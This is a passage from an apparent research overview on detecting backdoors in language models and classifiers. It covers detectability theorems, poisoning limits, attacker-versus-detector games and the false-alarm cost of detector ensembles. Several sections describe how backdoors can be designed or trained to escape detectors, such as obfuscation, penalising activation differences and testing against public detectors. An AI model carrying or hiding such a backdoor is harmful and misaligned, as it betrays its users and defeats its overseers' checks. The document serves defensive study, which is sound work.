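4. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
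5. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the complete function and the input, can also draw random inputs with the function's answers, and must decide which pair it is.

The attacker has a lot of freedom here but doesn't choose the trigger. If it did, the defender's task could be impossible. Suppose every function in F answers 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that answers 1 for the trigger, then switch to one that answers 1 for another input picked at random. The defender would see a function and an unrelated input on which it answers 0, and the clean pair would look the same.

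With a random trigger, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is:

max(½, 1 − c · VC(F) · ε)

The number c is a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions F is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "flag messages longer than t words" have a VC dimension of 1. These rules can flag or pass any one message, but none of them can flag the shorter of two messages and pass the longer.

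Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000, and ignore the constant. If ε is one in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender can win 99.9% of the time. If ε is one in a hundred, the product is 10, so the second expression is −9 and the defender can only guess.

In the first case, the defender can use learning to work out what the answer should have been. They draw about 200,000 random inputs, record the received function's answers, and use them to predict its answer to the suspicious input. The sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ. The defender repeats the prediction with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. With the constants in the proof, this strategy wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

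No detector catches every backdoor in the second case, because the attacker can restrict the game to 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. Changing one answer affects 0.1% of those inputs, below the 1% allowed. The new pattern is as legitimate as the old one, so nothing shows that anyone changed it.

### Why an efficient defense can still be impossible

The theorem sets no limit on the defender's computing time, and the prediction method in its proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defense if ε is small enough.

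Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for the class of circuits, which are programs built from logic gates. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, so the answers to other inputs don't help the defender predict the right answer to the trigger. The attacker then changes the answer for the trigger alone and obfuscates the program, which means rewriting it so that no efficient test can distinguish it from a similar program with the same behavior. An efficient detector therefore can't find the special case in the code and can do almost no better than guess. A defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win, because changing the answer to one input out of an enormous number makes ε extremely small.

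Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only needs to count the questions that the suspicious input passes through. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a billion reaches a particular answer 30 questions deep. A change that affects very few inputs must involve such a deep path in either the original or the backdoored tree, and the original is unlikely to send a random input down one. An unusually deep path is therefore a good reason to raise an alarm. Like the activation checks described earlier, this method examines how the model reached its answer.

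### What an attacker can do with poisoned data alone

The cryptographic attackers write their secret into the model or tamper with its random numbers, neither of which a contributor to a dataset can do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limitation matters when the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

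When poisoning works, the model has learned the attacker's rule from labeled examples. A defender with as many labeled examples of the same kind could run the same training and learn the rule too. If a secret key or anything else makes the rule too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's own training will fail.

Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained their own models on labeled lists reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides stayed at about 50%, the rate for guessing. The attacker's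 models had memorized many of their training examples but not learned the rule.

The attacker and defender also did about equally well on more realistic triggers. For a grammatical trigger, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%. For a writing-style trigger, the figures were 79% and 80%.

These results are about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, which is easier than noticing the first triggered prompt. A firm usually has no labeled examples of triggered prompts until an attack has happened. Kaneko partly addresses this with a test that used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and took the labels from the backdoored model's responses. This worked well for triggers made of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but it often failed for ten.

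### Why the results don't contradict each other

The theorems give the detector different evidence and the attacker different powers:

| Work | What the detector has | What the attacker can choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | The training data | Changes to a small share of the examples | Detection needs an assumption about the data or the attack |
| Pichler and colleagues | The training data and the exact clean distribution | Any sufficiently different distribution of altered data | No universal detector, unless there are few possible examples |
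| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers to its queries | Changes to the model itself | No efficient way to find a difference |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | The full model and training data | The random numbers used in training | No efficient test, for certain simple networks |
| Christiano and colleagues | The full model and one suspicious input | The original and backdoored functions, but not the trigger | Detection is possible if ε is small enough, but may take too long |
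| Kaneko | The full model and labeled triggers | The labels of poisoned data | The defender can learn any rule that the attacker can plant |

A model can therefore pass an inspection before release, and its backdoor can still be detected when a triggered prompt arrives. The signature backdoor, for example, passes any efficient test that relies only on the model's answers. But someone who has the weights and finds the signature checker in them can run it on each input to detect a valid signature, even though they could not produce one themselves.

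### How far this reaches language models

Most of these proofs concern classifiers or simple functions, and Khaddaj and colleagues tested only images. Choudhary and colleagues report that other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models in theory, but only by using a form of obfuscation that is still impractical. The cryptographic results matter most to the firm when it downloads a model from a stranger, who could have altered the weights directly, and less when a vendor supplies poisoned conversations.

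The positive theorem is also hard to apply. If a language model with 8 billion weights had a VC dimension of 8 billion, the formula without its constant would guarantee better than guessing only if the backdoor affected fewer than about one prompt in 16 billion. A trigger might be that rare, but nobody could check this by sampling prompts. A real attacker also usually picks the trigger. If they choose a word like "blarn", which customers never use, the defender may learn little from the model's answers to ordinary prompts about how it should answer a prompt containing that word.

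Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce the kind of obfuscation in their proof, though they think a trained model could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They suggest giving the defender more information about how the model was made, since knowing the original secret key would make the trigger in their circuit example easy to detect. Their game also gives the attacker an advantage, which is knowing the detection strategy from the start. Someone who sells poisoned conversations to a vendor may not even know who will train on them.

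## The case that not knowing the detector handicaps the attacker

Some researchers think an attacker who doesn't know which detector they face is at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" in October 2025, because the attacker chooses the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This view requires only that a backdoor built to escape some detectors tends to be visible to others, so no single detector has to catch everything.

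### The design problem

Suppose an attacker can choose among many backdoor designs, which differ in their trigger, their hidden behavior and the way they enter the model. Let S(a) be the attack success rate of design a when nobody runs a detector. Let r_d(a) be the suspicion score that detector d gives to a typical triggered prompt, with an alarm above the threshold t_d. An attacker who knows that the firm runs detector 1 has this problem:

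Maximize S(a), subject to r₁(a) ≤ t₁

An attacker who doesn't know the detector, and wants to escape every detector on a list D, has a harder one:

Maximize S(a), subject to r_d(a) ≤ t_d for every d in D

Adding a detector to the list can rule out designs but can't make a rejected one usable again, so the best possible success rate either falls or stays the same. The size of the drop depends on how much overlap there is in the designs the detectors miss. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 working designs, and each of five detectors misses 30% of them. If the misses are independent, about 0.3⁵ of the designs escape all five, which is two or three designs. If the detectors all miss the same designs, 300 escape. An attack needs only one design, so even two or three would be enough for an attacker who could find them, but finding them is hard without the detectors to test on.

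The attacker may instead accept some risk and aim for a good average. If they think the firm runs detector d with probability q_d, they would choose the design with the highest expected success:

Σ_d q_d E_d(a)

The success rate E_d(a) of design a against detector d is the share of triggered prompts that get past the detector and produce the hidden behavior. Suppose the attacker thinks there is an 80% chance that the firm runs detector 1 and a 20% chance that it runs detector 2. A specialized design that succeeds 90% of the time against detector 1 and 10% against detector 2 has an expected success rate of 74%. A compromise that succeeds 60% of the time against either has an expected success rate of 60%. The attacker would choose the specialized design, and would then succeed only 10% of the time if the firm ran detector 2.

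### A game with three designs and three detectors

A small game shows what the attacker's ignorance is worth. There are three designs and three detectors, and each detector catches exactly one design:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Design B | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Design C | Misses | Misses | Catches |

If the firm runs only detector 1 and the attacker knows it, the attacker uses B or C and always escapes. If the firm picks one of the three detectors at random with equal chances, it catches any design one time in three, even if the attacker knows the odds. If the firm runs all three, it catches every design but also gets the false alarms of all three.

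The firm has to run each detector with equal probability. If the probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, an attacker who knew this would use C and escape 80% of the time. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above 1/3, so a firm that runs one detector at a time can't guarantee catching more than a third of attacks. A firm that keeps its choice secret but picks the most popular detector may do much worse, because the attacker can guess it.

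Research on altered images has reached similar conclusions. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example with two classifiers in which the attacker fails half the time, whatever attack they choose. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves, in its model of the problem, that for any classifier without randomness, some randomized classifier does better in the worst case. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender's best random mix minimizes the greatest loss an attacker can cause, so it makes sense even if the attacker behaves irrationally. In the tests in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), a mix weighted by game theory protected image classifiers better than an equal mix did.

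In the toy game, at least one detector catches each design. If there were a fourth design that all three detectors missed, the attacker would always use it, and neither choosing a detector at random nor running all three would help the firm. The same would happen if detector 3 caught B instead of C, because C would then escape all three. So whether the attacker's ignorance matters in practice depends on whether real backdoors resemble the designs in the game.

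### Committing early

The clearest study of early commitment is *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021). It examined tools that slightly alter people's photos before they post them online. If a company trains a facial recognition model on the altered photos, the model should fail to recognize those people in unaltered ones. One of these tools, Fawkes, had more than 500,000 downloads. The usual roles are reversed in this study, since the people posting photos are the attackers and the company is the defender.

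Once the company has copied a photo, the photo's owner can't change the alteration, which then has to fool every model the company trains later. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed if the company switched to a model published in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool released in January 2021, failed against a model that the team built from CLIP, an image model OpenAI released the same month. Better tools would not have protected the photos already copied. Because faces change slowly, the company could ignore newer photos and train only on those it knew how to handle.

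The company could also respond without waiting for better models. Because anyone could run the tools, it could use them to alter a set of public photos and train a model to resist the changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that this worked and that a company could detect altered photos with near-perfect accuracy.

The firm with the customer assistant has part of this advantage. It can keep the conversations it bought and the prompts it received, and check them again whenever a better detector appears. But it can't safely wait for that detector, because the assistant may do harm in the meantime. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also note that the defender, not the attacker, commits first when the attacker alters the input at the time of use. A backdoor attack combines the two situations, because the attacker commits early to the trigger but not to the rest of the prompt.

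### Little or no feedback

Fawkes users also couldn't tell whether it had worked, because they had no access to the company's model. Studies of backdoors differ on how much feedback the attacker gets. *Patronus* (2025) assumes that an attacker who controls a model's pretraining knows nothing about the victim's data, fine-tuning or running system. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* assumes that the attacker can prompt the released model and see its replies, but can't control how the victim runs it.

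It can be hard for the attacker to tell from a reply why an attack failed. Suppose the attacker sends a message containing "blarn" and the assistant doesn't approve the refund. The firm's detector may have flagged the message, the vendor may have removed the poisoned conversations, later training may have weakened the backdoor, or the firm may never have bought the data. The attacker would need a different correction in each case.

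### Requirements that conflict

Committing early and getting poor feedback would matter little to an attacker who could easily escape every detector with one design. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is possible for someone who controls how certain simple networks are built. Several studies suggest that it is difficult for attackers who have to work through ordinary training.

One conflict is over how much data to poison. In a study of backdoors in classifiers that screen for harmful content, Anthropic reasoned that fewer poisoned examples would be easier to hide. It also noted that the classifier's owner may notice before release if the backdoor makes the classifier much easier to fool in general. But too few examples fail to plant a backdoor, as happened with 100 documents in Anthropic's pretraining experiment.

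Choosing a trigger can involve a similar conflict. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) report in *AdvBDGen* that triggers easy to install tend to be repetitive, while varied ones can be hard to install, although their method reduced this conflict.

Reducing one sign of a backdoor can also leave others in place. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, ran ten attacks on image classifiers and measured the traces each one left in the picture, the activations and the weights. Their results, by type of attack, were:

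| Type of attack | Picture | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch or overlay | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Nearly invisible change | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to blend in with clean activations | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Poisoned examples with correct labels | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls the training or the model | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

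No type of attack kept its traces low everywhere. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) had earlier found that weight-based defenses could easily counter attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the image and the activations.

These comparisons don't rule out a design with low traces everywhere, because most of the attacks had a narrower aim. Some of the low traces may also come from backdoors that barely worked. With little poisoned data, one of the attacks designed to blend in succeeded on fewer than 3% of triggered pictures in three of the four datasets.

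### A backdoor built to escape the wrong kind of detector

A test on language models comes closer to the situation in the toy game. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a detector that doesn't look at activations. It makes many copies of the model with slightly different weights and measures how each copy's loss changes. The loss here is a measure of how unlikely a copy finds the original model's reply to a message. If two messages rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector compares each new message x with a set of trusted messages z:

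C(x) = average over z of Corr( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w) )

Here ℓ is the loss, w is a copy's weights, and the correlation is taken over all the copies. A low C(x) means that the trusted messages don't explain how the model handled the new one. These numbers are invented:

| Copy of the model | Trusted message | New clean message | Triggered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
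| 3 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with trusted message | – | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Keenan and colleagues compared this method with four detectors that use activations. They tested all five on backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one version, the backdoor's training had included a penalty for any visible difference between clean and triggered activations. The AUROCs were:

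| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, after the longest training | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

The training that hid the backdoor from activation-based detectors did nothing to hide it from the new method. This is what the third view predicts when an attacker prepares for the wrong kind of detector. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker prepared for both kinds.

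Keenan and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect a conflict. Changing a model's weights in some directions quickly damages its normal answers, while changing them in other directions hardly affects those answers. A backdoor that relied on the sensitive directions would probably hurt ordinary performance, so a well-hidden one should rely mostly on the others. Its loss would then vary separately from the loss on clean messages, and the detector measures this separation. Real models don't separate the two kinds of direction perfectly, so exceptions are possible.

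### Trade-offs inside the model

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, October 2026) reports that suppressing one internal sign of a backdoor produced another. Russinovich, a Microsoft researcher, trained models to behave as if any text between two secret markers did not exist. In the simpler versions, a linear probe could still identify the hidden content 57% to 79% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Stronger versions reduced the probe's accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, but attention from the rest of the prompt to the marked text fell well below normal. Three further attempts to hide both signs while keeping the backdoor working also failed.

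Russinovich leaves open whether some attack could avoid this trade-off. Most of the tests also assumed the defender already knew or suspected what the markers were. Searches that started without this knowledge did not find the markers.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, suggest a similar trade-off for adapters. They expect that an attacker who made the weights less conspicuous would have to give up some of the backdoor's effectiveness, but they did not test this. Their detector calculates 20 statistics from an adapter's weights. For each of three small models, it correctly classified 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters that had not been used to build it. The backdoored adapters used to build it had the same two triggers as those in the test, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that it would detect backdoors with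 other triggers.

### How the attacker can recover some of the advantage

The firm is more likely to download a well-known detector than to invent one, and the attacker can download it too. A later paper by the law professor Peter Swire, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, gives firewalls and mass-market software as examples of defenses that many organizations may share. Someone who learns to beat one copy can beat the others. If nearly all firms chose among five public detectors, an attacker could test a design on all five before releasing it. The attacker would still face any conflict between evading one detector and evading another, but would get feedback from the tests.

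An attacker may be able to practice on a detector that only resembles the firm's. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* found that attacks aimed at two different types of image model could also work against many other defenses. But an attack that works on a substitute can fail on the real target. The makers of Fawkes and LowKey tuned their tools on existing facial recognition models, and the tools failed on newer ones. Russinovich tried tuning an attack to an approximation of what the detector measured, but the attack still registered as abnormal on the real detector, and the backdoor didn't work properly.

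Different detectors can also do poorly on the same backdoor. In the tests by Keenan and colleagues, all four activation-based detectors performed badly on the software-engineer trigger, although nobody had designed that backdoor to evade them. A firm that chose among those four at random would gain little protection. The firm would do better to choose among detectors that rely on different signs.

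Secrets can also leak, for example when an employee changes jobs or a security vendor names the firm as a customer. According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), keeping a design secret makes the attacker's work harder, but an attacker who adapts can get around the secrecy.

Repeated access has a similar effect. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a hidden defense to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may stop the first intruder, but anyone who sees this happen will walk around it next time. A hidden camera reveals much less, because an intruder can pass it many times without noticing. A detector that returns an error message for a flagged prompt is like the pit, while one that silently alerts staff is more like the camera. With a silent alert, the firm must find another way to prevent harm, such as delaying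 all refunds by an hour.

### Secret methods and secret choices

Swire also considers a defender who keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. Even a perfect map from the last attack would then be useless. Keeping the pits' current locations secret is different from hiding that the defender uses pits.

Cryptographers make the same distinction. Kerckhoffs' principle, from the 19th century, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. Defenders can easily use different keys in different places, which limits the damage from a leak. They can also calculate how hard a key is to guess if it is random, which nobody can do for a method.

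In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's method will stay secret, but they allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by sending queries. Fresh randomness for each input qualifies, as long as the attacker knows the probabilities. A firm could therefore publish its list of detectors and keep secret only which one it randomly picks. If it picks after buying the data, the choice can't have leaked while the attacker was designing the trigger.

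A choice among three detectors is still a much weaker secret than a cryptographic key. An attacker has one chance in three of guessing the detector, compared with about one in 3 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit key. Keeping the choice secret protects the firm only to the extent that its detectors catch different designs.

How often the firm chooses a detector also matters. Suppose an attacker in the toy game has planted design A and sends five triggered prompts. If the firm chooses a detector once and keeps it, there is a one in three chance that it stops all five, and otherwise all five get through. If the firm chooses again for each prompt, it has an 87% chance of catching at least one, but a 99.6% chance of letting at least one through. Choosing each time is better if a single alarm lets the firm find the backdoor and shut it down before much harm occurs, while keeping one detector is better if the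 attacker needs only one success, at least until the attacker can plant a different design.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defense against attackers who are unaware of it. They add that Carlini and Wagner, who included such attackers in their 2017 paper, regret not making clear that they did so only to expose very weak defenses. A fair test of the third view would therefore give the attacker every detector on the firm's list and the odds of each being chosen, allow plenty of time to prepare, and hide only the final choice. Neither Keenan and colleagues nor Russinovich ran such a test on their backdoored language models.

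## Do several detectors together justify their false alarms?

A firm that runs several detectors at once no longer has to keep its choice of detector secret, but it gets the false alarms of all of them. People who think triggers leave measurable traces can argue that each new detector covers another kind of trace. Skeptics can answer that a new detector may miss the same prompts as the old ones and still flag thousands more harmless messages. Either side could be right, depending on how much the detectors' errors overlap.

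### From purchase to log

In their final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters on the running system and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. For the firm with the customer assistant, a full workflow might be:

1. Check where the training conversations and the base model came from.
2. Scan the model before launch and put any trigger the scan finds on a watchlist.
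3. Run a cheap text filter and the watchlist on every prompt.
4. Run slower tests on the prompts that the filter flags.
5. Block the prompts that still look suspicious, rewrite them or send them to a person.
6. Record the outcome and use the records to adjust the thresholds and the watchlist.

The base model needs checking as well as the purchased data, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data survived later clean training. It still worked some of the time when only 0.0005% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

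For the third step, *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) suggests a more flexible watchlist. A second language model checks each prompt for exact matches to the candidate triggers and for text with a similar meaning.

The slower tests run only on prompts the filter flags, so they cannot catch a backdoored prompt that it misses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ONION caught 2% to 20% of prompts with a writing-style trigger. Even if the next test caught 90% of the prompts it received, the two together would catch at most 18% of those with the trigger. The firm should therefore also run the slower test in other cases, such as when the assistant is about to approve a refund.

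### Scans before launch

In November 2026, two companies that sell security products described threats that a defender can address in the first two steps. Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify abnormal edits to a model's weights. The title of TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* comes from the advice that accompanied this research.

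The other company is CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage process for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. (LoRA is the most common type of adapter.)

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows how two checks on an adapter can complement each other. One runs the adapter on test prompts, which takes longer as prompts are added and works only if some of them resemble the unknown trigger. The other measures the size of the adapter's weight changes and runs no prompts. In the paper's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second check separated all the backdoored adapters from the clean ones, so those tests can't show whether using both checks would be better than using the second alone. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consider it impractical to run test prompts on thousands of adapters,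 which is a reason to check the weights first.

False alarms are much easier to tolerate at this stage because a firm examines few models. The defenses in Microsoft's study of edited weights had a false positive rate of 9.7%. At that rate, a firm that scanned 20 clean models a year would get about two false alarms, and could have an expert spend a week on each. These rates are less certain than those for prompts because researchers rarely have many clean models to test on. For one model family, Khilar set the threshold using a single clean model.

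### Ten attacks in a million prompts

Suppose the assistant receives a million prompts a day, and ten of them contain the trigger. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches nine of the ten. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the share of prompts that are triggered, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. The result is 0.09%, which means about one alarm in 1,100 is a real attack. At the 5% false positive rate common in research papers, it would be about one in 5,600.

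A second detector with the same rates changes these figures a lot, as long as the two make their mistakes independently. If the firm acts only when both flag a prompt, the rates multiply, giving 81% and 0.01%. If it acts when either does, the detectors miss a triggered prompt only when both miss it, which happens 1% of the time, but they flag 1.99% of clean prompts. A third detector allows a majority vote:

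| Rule | Triggered prompts caught | False alarms | Real attacks among alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.0 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Both of two | 8.1 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| Either of two | 9.9 | 19,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| At least two of three | 9.7 | 300 | 1 in 32 |

The majority vote does better than a single detector in every column, because one detector's mistake can't decide the outcome.

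The firm could instead keep one detector and raise its threshold until it produced only 100 false alarms a day, but it might then miss many more attacks. *DWT-Fusion* (2026) studied a related task, detecting text written by AI, and had several detectors vote. On one dataset, the voting method that did best at a 1% false positive rate caught 94% of AI-written texts at that rate, but only 48% at a rate of 0.1%. On another dataset, combining the detectors improved the AUROC, yet every method still did poorly at low false positive rates. A better AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a combination will help when attacks are very rare.

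### When detectors make the same mistakes

The figures for several detectors assume independent errors. The next table shows what happens to two detectors if their errors coincide completely:

| Errors that coincide | Both must flag | Either may flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 caught, 100 false alarms | 9.9 caught, 19,900 false alarms |
| Missed attacks | 9 caught, 100 false alarms | 9 caught, 19,900 false alarms |
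| False alarms | 8.1 caught, 10,000 false alarms | 9.9 caught, 10,000 false alarms |
| Both kinds | 9 caught, 10,000 false alarms | 9 caught, 10,000 false alarms |

If both detectors miss the same backdoored prompt, acting on either alarm nearly doubles the false alarms and catches nothing new. Requiring both alarms then works better than expected, because both detectors catch the same nine prompts. But if they flag the same innocent prompts, requiring both alarms removes no false alarms.

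Partial overlap matters too. For two detectors with the same false positive rate p, the chance that both flag a clean prompt is:

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

ρ is the correlation between the detectors' false alarms. With p at 1% and ρ at only 0.1, the firm would get about 1,090 false alarms a day, instead of the 100 it would get with no correlation.

No published study seems to have measured how well separate detectors of backdoored prompts work together. *ParaFuzz* (2023) and *RAP* both compared STRIP, ONION and RAP on the same attacks, but neither combined them. Average scores from such comparisons don't show whether two detectors miss the same prompts.

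Some detectors are weak against the same kinds of trigger. In *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), neither STRIP nor RAP, which rely on much the same sign, caught more than half of the prompts with a grammatical trigger. The activation-based detectors that Keenan and colleagues tested also shared a weakness to the software-engineer trigger.

A weak backdoor can also make different detectors fail together. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) examined detectors of backdoored image classifiers. Earlier papers had reported that two of these detectors caught 95% and 100% of backdoored models when 5% of the training data was poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, they caught 54% and 72%. If their misses were independent, at least one would catch 87% of the models. If the better detector caught every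 model that the other did, using both would still catch only 72%.

ONION and ConfGuard may make a better pair, because ONION checks the prompt while ConfGuard checks the reply, and they raise false alarms on different innocent messages. But both would probably miss an attack in which a natural question about a politician triggers a slanted answer with no fixed wording.

Running one detector several times is a more limited remedy. *BlackMirror* (2026) checks prompts for image generators by producing images from several variations of each prompt and taking a vote. Voting reduced the false positive rate by about 5% on average, because a trigger's effect tends to persist across the images while harmless differences vary. Voting can't help if the detector doesn't recognize the trigger's effect in any of the images.

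### TrojAI's ensembles

The most detailed evidence on combined detectors comes from two TrojAI studies, but they concern detectors of whole models, not prompts. Each detector gave every model in a competition round a probability of containing a backdoor. The program's analysts later combined these recorded probabilities into ensembles, or joint detectors, without running the original detectors again. They measured performance by cross-entropy loss, which for one model is:

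−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the probability the detector output. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. A detector that always output 50% would score 0.693.

The first study covered rounds 1 to 9 and used between 5 and 20 of the better detectors in each. The analysts tried a weighted sum that can ignore unhelpful detectors, called LASSO, and a more flexible method called a support vector machine (SVM). They fitted both on one set of models and tested them on another. The losses on the second set were:

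| Round and task | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2, images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment of reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment of reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8, answering questions | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
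| 9, mixed language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

An ensemble had the lowest loss in all nine rounds on the models used for fitting, but in only five rounds on new models. LASSO in round 2 and the SVM in round 8 did worse than answering 50% every time. The report's discussion lists round 6 as a success for the ensembles, but the figures show that the best single detector beat both of them.

This comparison slightly favors single detectors, because the table lists whichever one turned out best. But in each of the four rounds that the ensembles lost, a defender who chose the single detector with the lowest loss on the first set would still have beaten both ensembles on the second set.

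Reese and colleagues blame overfitting, where a method learns accidental patterns in its training data, and detectors that are too similar. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs was 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Some pairs were almost identical, partly because the analysts counted successive versions of a team's detector as separate detectors.

These correlations overstate how much the errors overlapped, because accurate detectors agree whenever both are right. If half the models are backdoored, two yes-or-no detectors that are each right 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.64 even if their errors are independent. In most rounds, 4% to 14% of clean models misled at least half of the teams' best detectors, which is clearer evidence of shared errors. If five detectors each misjudged 10% of clean models independently, less than 1% of clean models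 would mislead three or more of them.

The second study covered only rounds 3 and 6, and its results were better. It used random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. The losses on new models were:

| Detectors in the forest | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors (17 and 7) | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A selected few (5 and 4) | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Those of the best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |

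To choose the smaller sets, the analysts grouped detectors that ranked the models in a similar order, took the best from each group and dropped those that added little. In round 3 they also added a detector from an underrepresented team. Five detectors from three teams did practically as well as all seventeen, so the variety of detectors mattered more than their number. In round 6 the smaller set was also steadier, with a worst loss of 0.327 over 1,000 repeats on random parts of the data, compared with 0.499 for all seven detectors.

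The random forest succeeded in round 6 where LASSO and the SVM had failed with the same detectors, so how a defender combines detectors also matters. A firm would struggle to learn the best combination for prompts because it has no labeled triggered prompts, whereas TrojAI's analysts had hundreds of labeled models. A simple vote avoids that problem. Half of TrojAI's models were backdoored, so the studies don't show how an ensemble would perform when only ten inputs in a million are triggered.

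### Delay and cost

If a person needs one minute to check an alarm, checking 10,000 false alarms a day takes 167 hours, or about 21 full-time staff. Checking every prompt flagged by either of two independent detectors would require about 41 staff, while checking only those flagged by both would take less than two hours a day. Staff would also find it hard to stay attentive if only one alarm in 1,100 was real.

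Running the slow tests only on flagged prompts saves machine time. Suppose such a test occupies a machine for seven seconds, roughly what UniGuardian took per prompt on a 32-billion-parameter model. Testing all of the day's million prompts would keep 81 machines busy around the clock, while testing 10,000 would need one. ConfGuard adds far less delay than the perplexity filter, so a firm that can see the model's token probabilities could use ConfGuard as the first check instead and run it on every reply.

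If detectors run at the same time, the customer waits for the slowest. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) combined 15 detectors that look for names and other identifying details in medical text. The recommended setup leaves out two large language models that took 10 to 100 times as long per document without improving detection. It acts when any of the remaining 13 detectors raises an alarm. That rule suits this task because a miss can expose a patient, while a false alarm only hides a harmless word.

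### Who gets the false alarms

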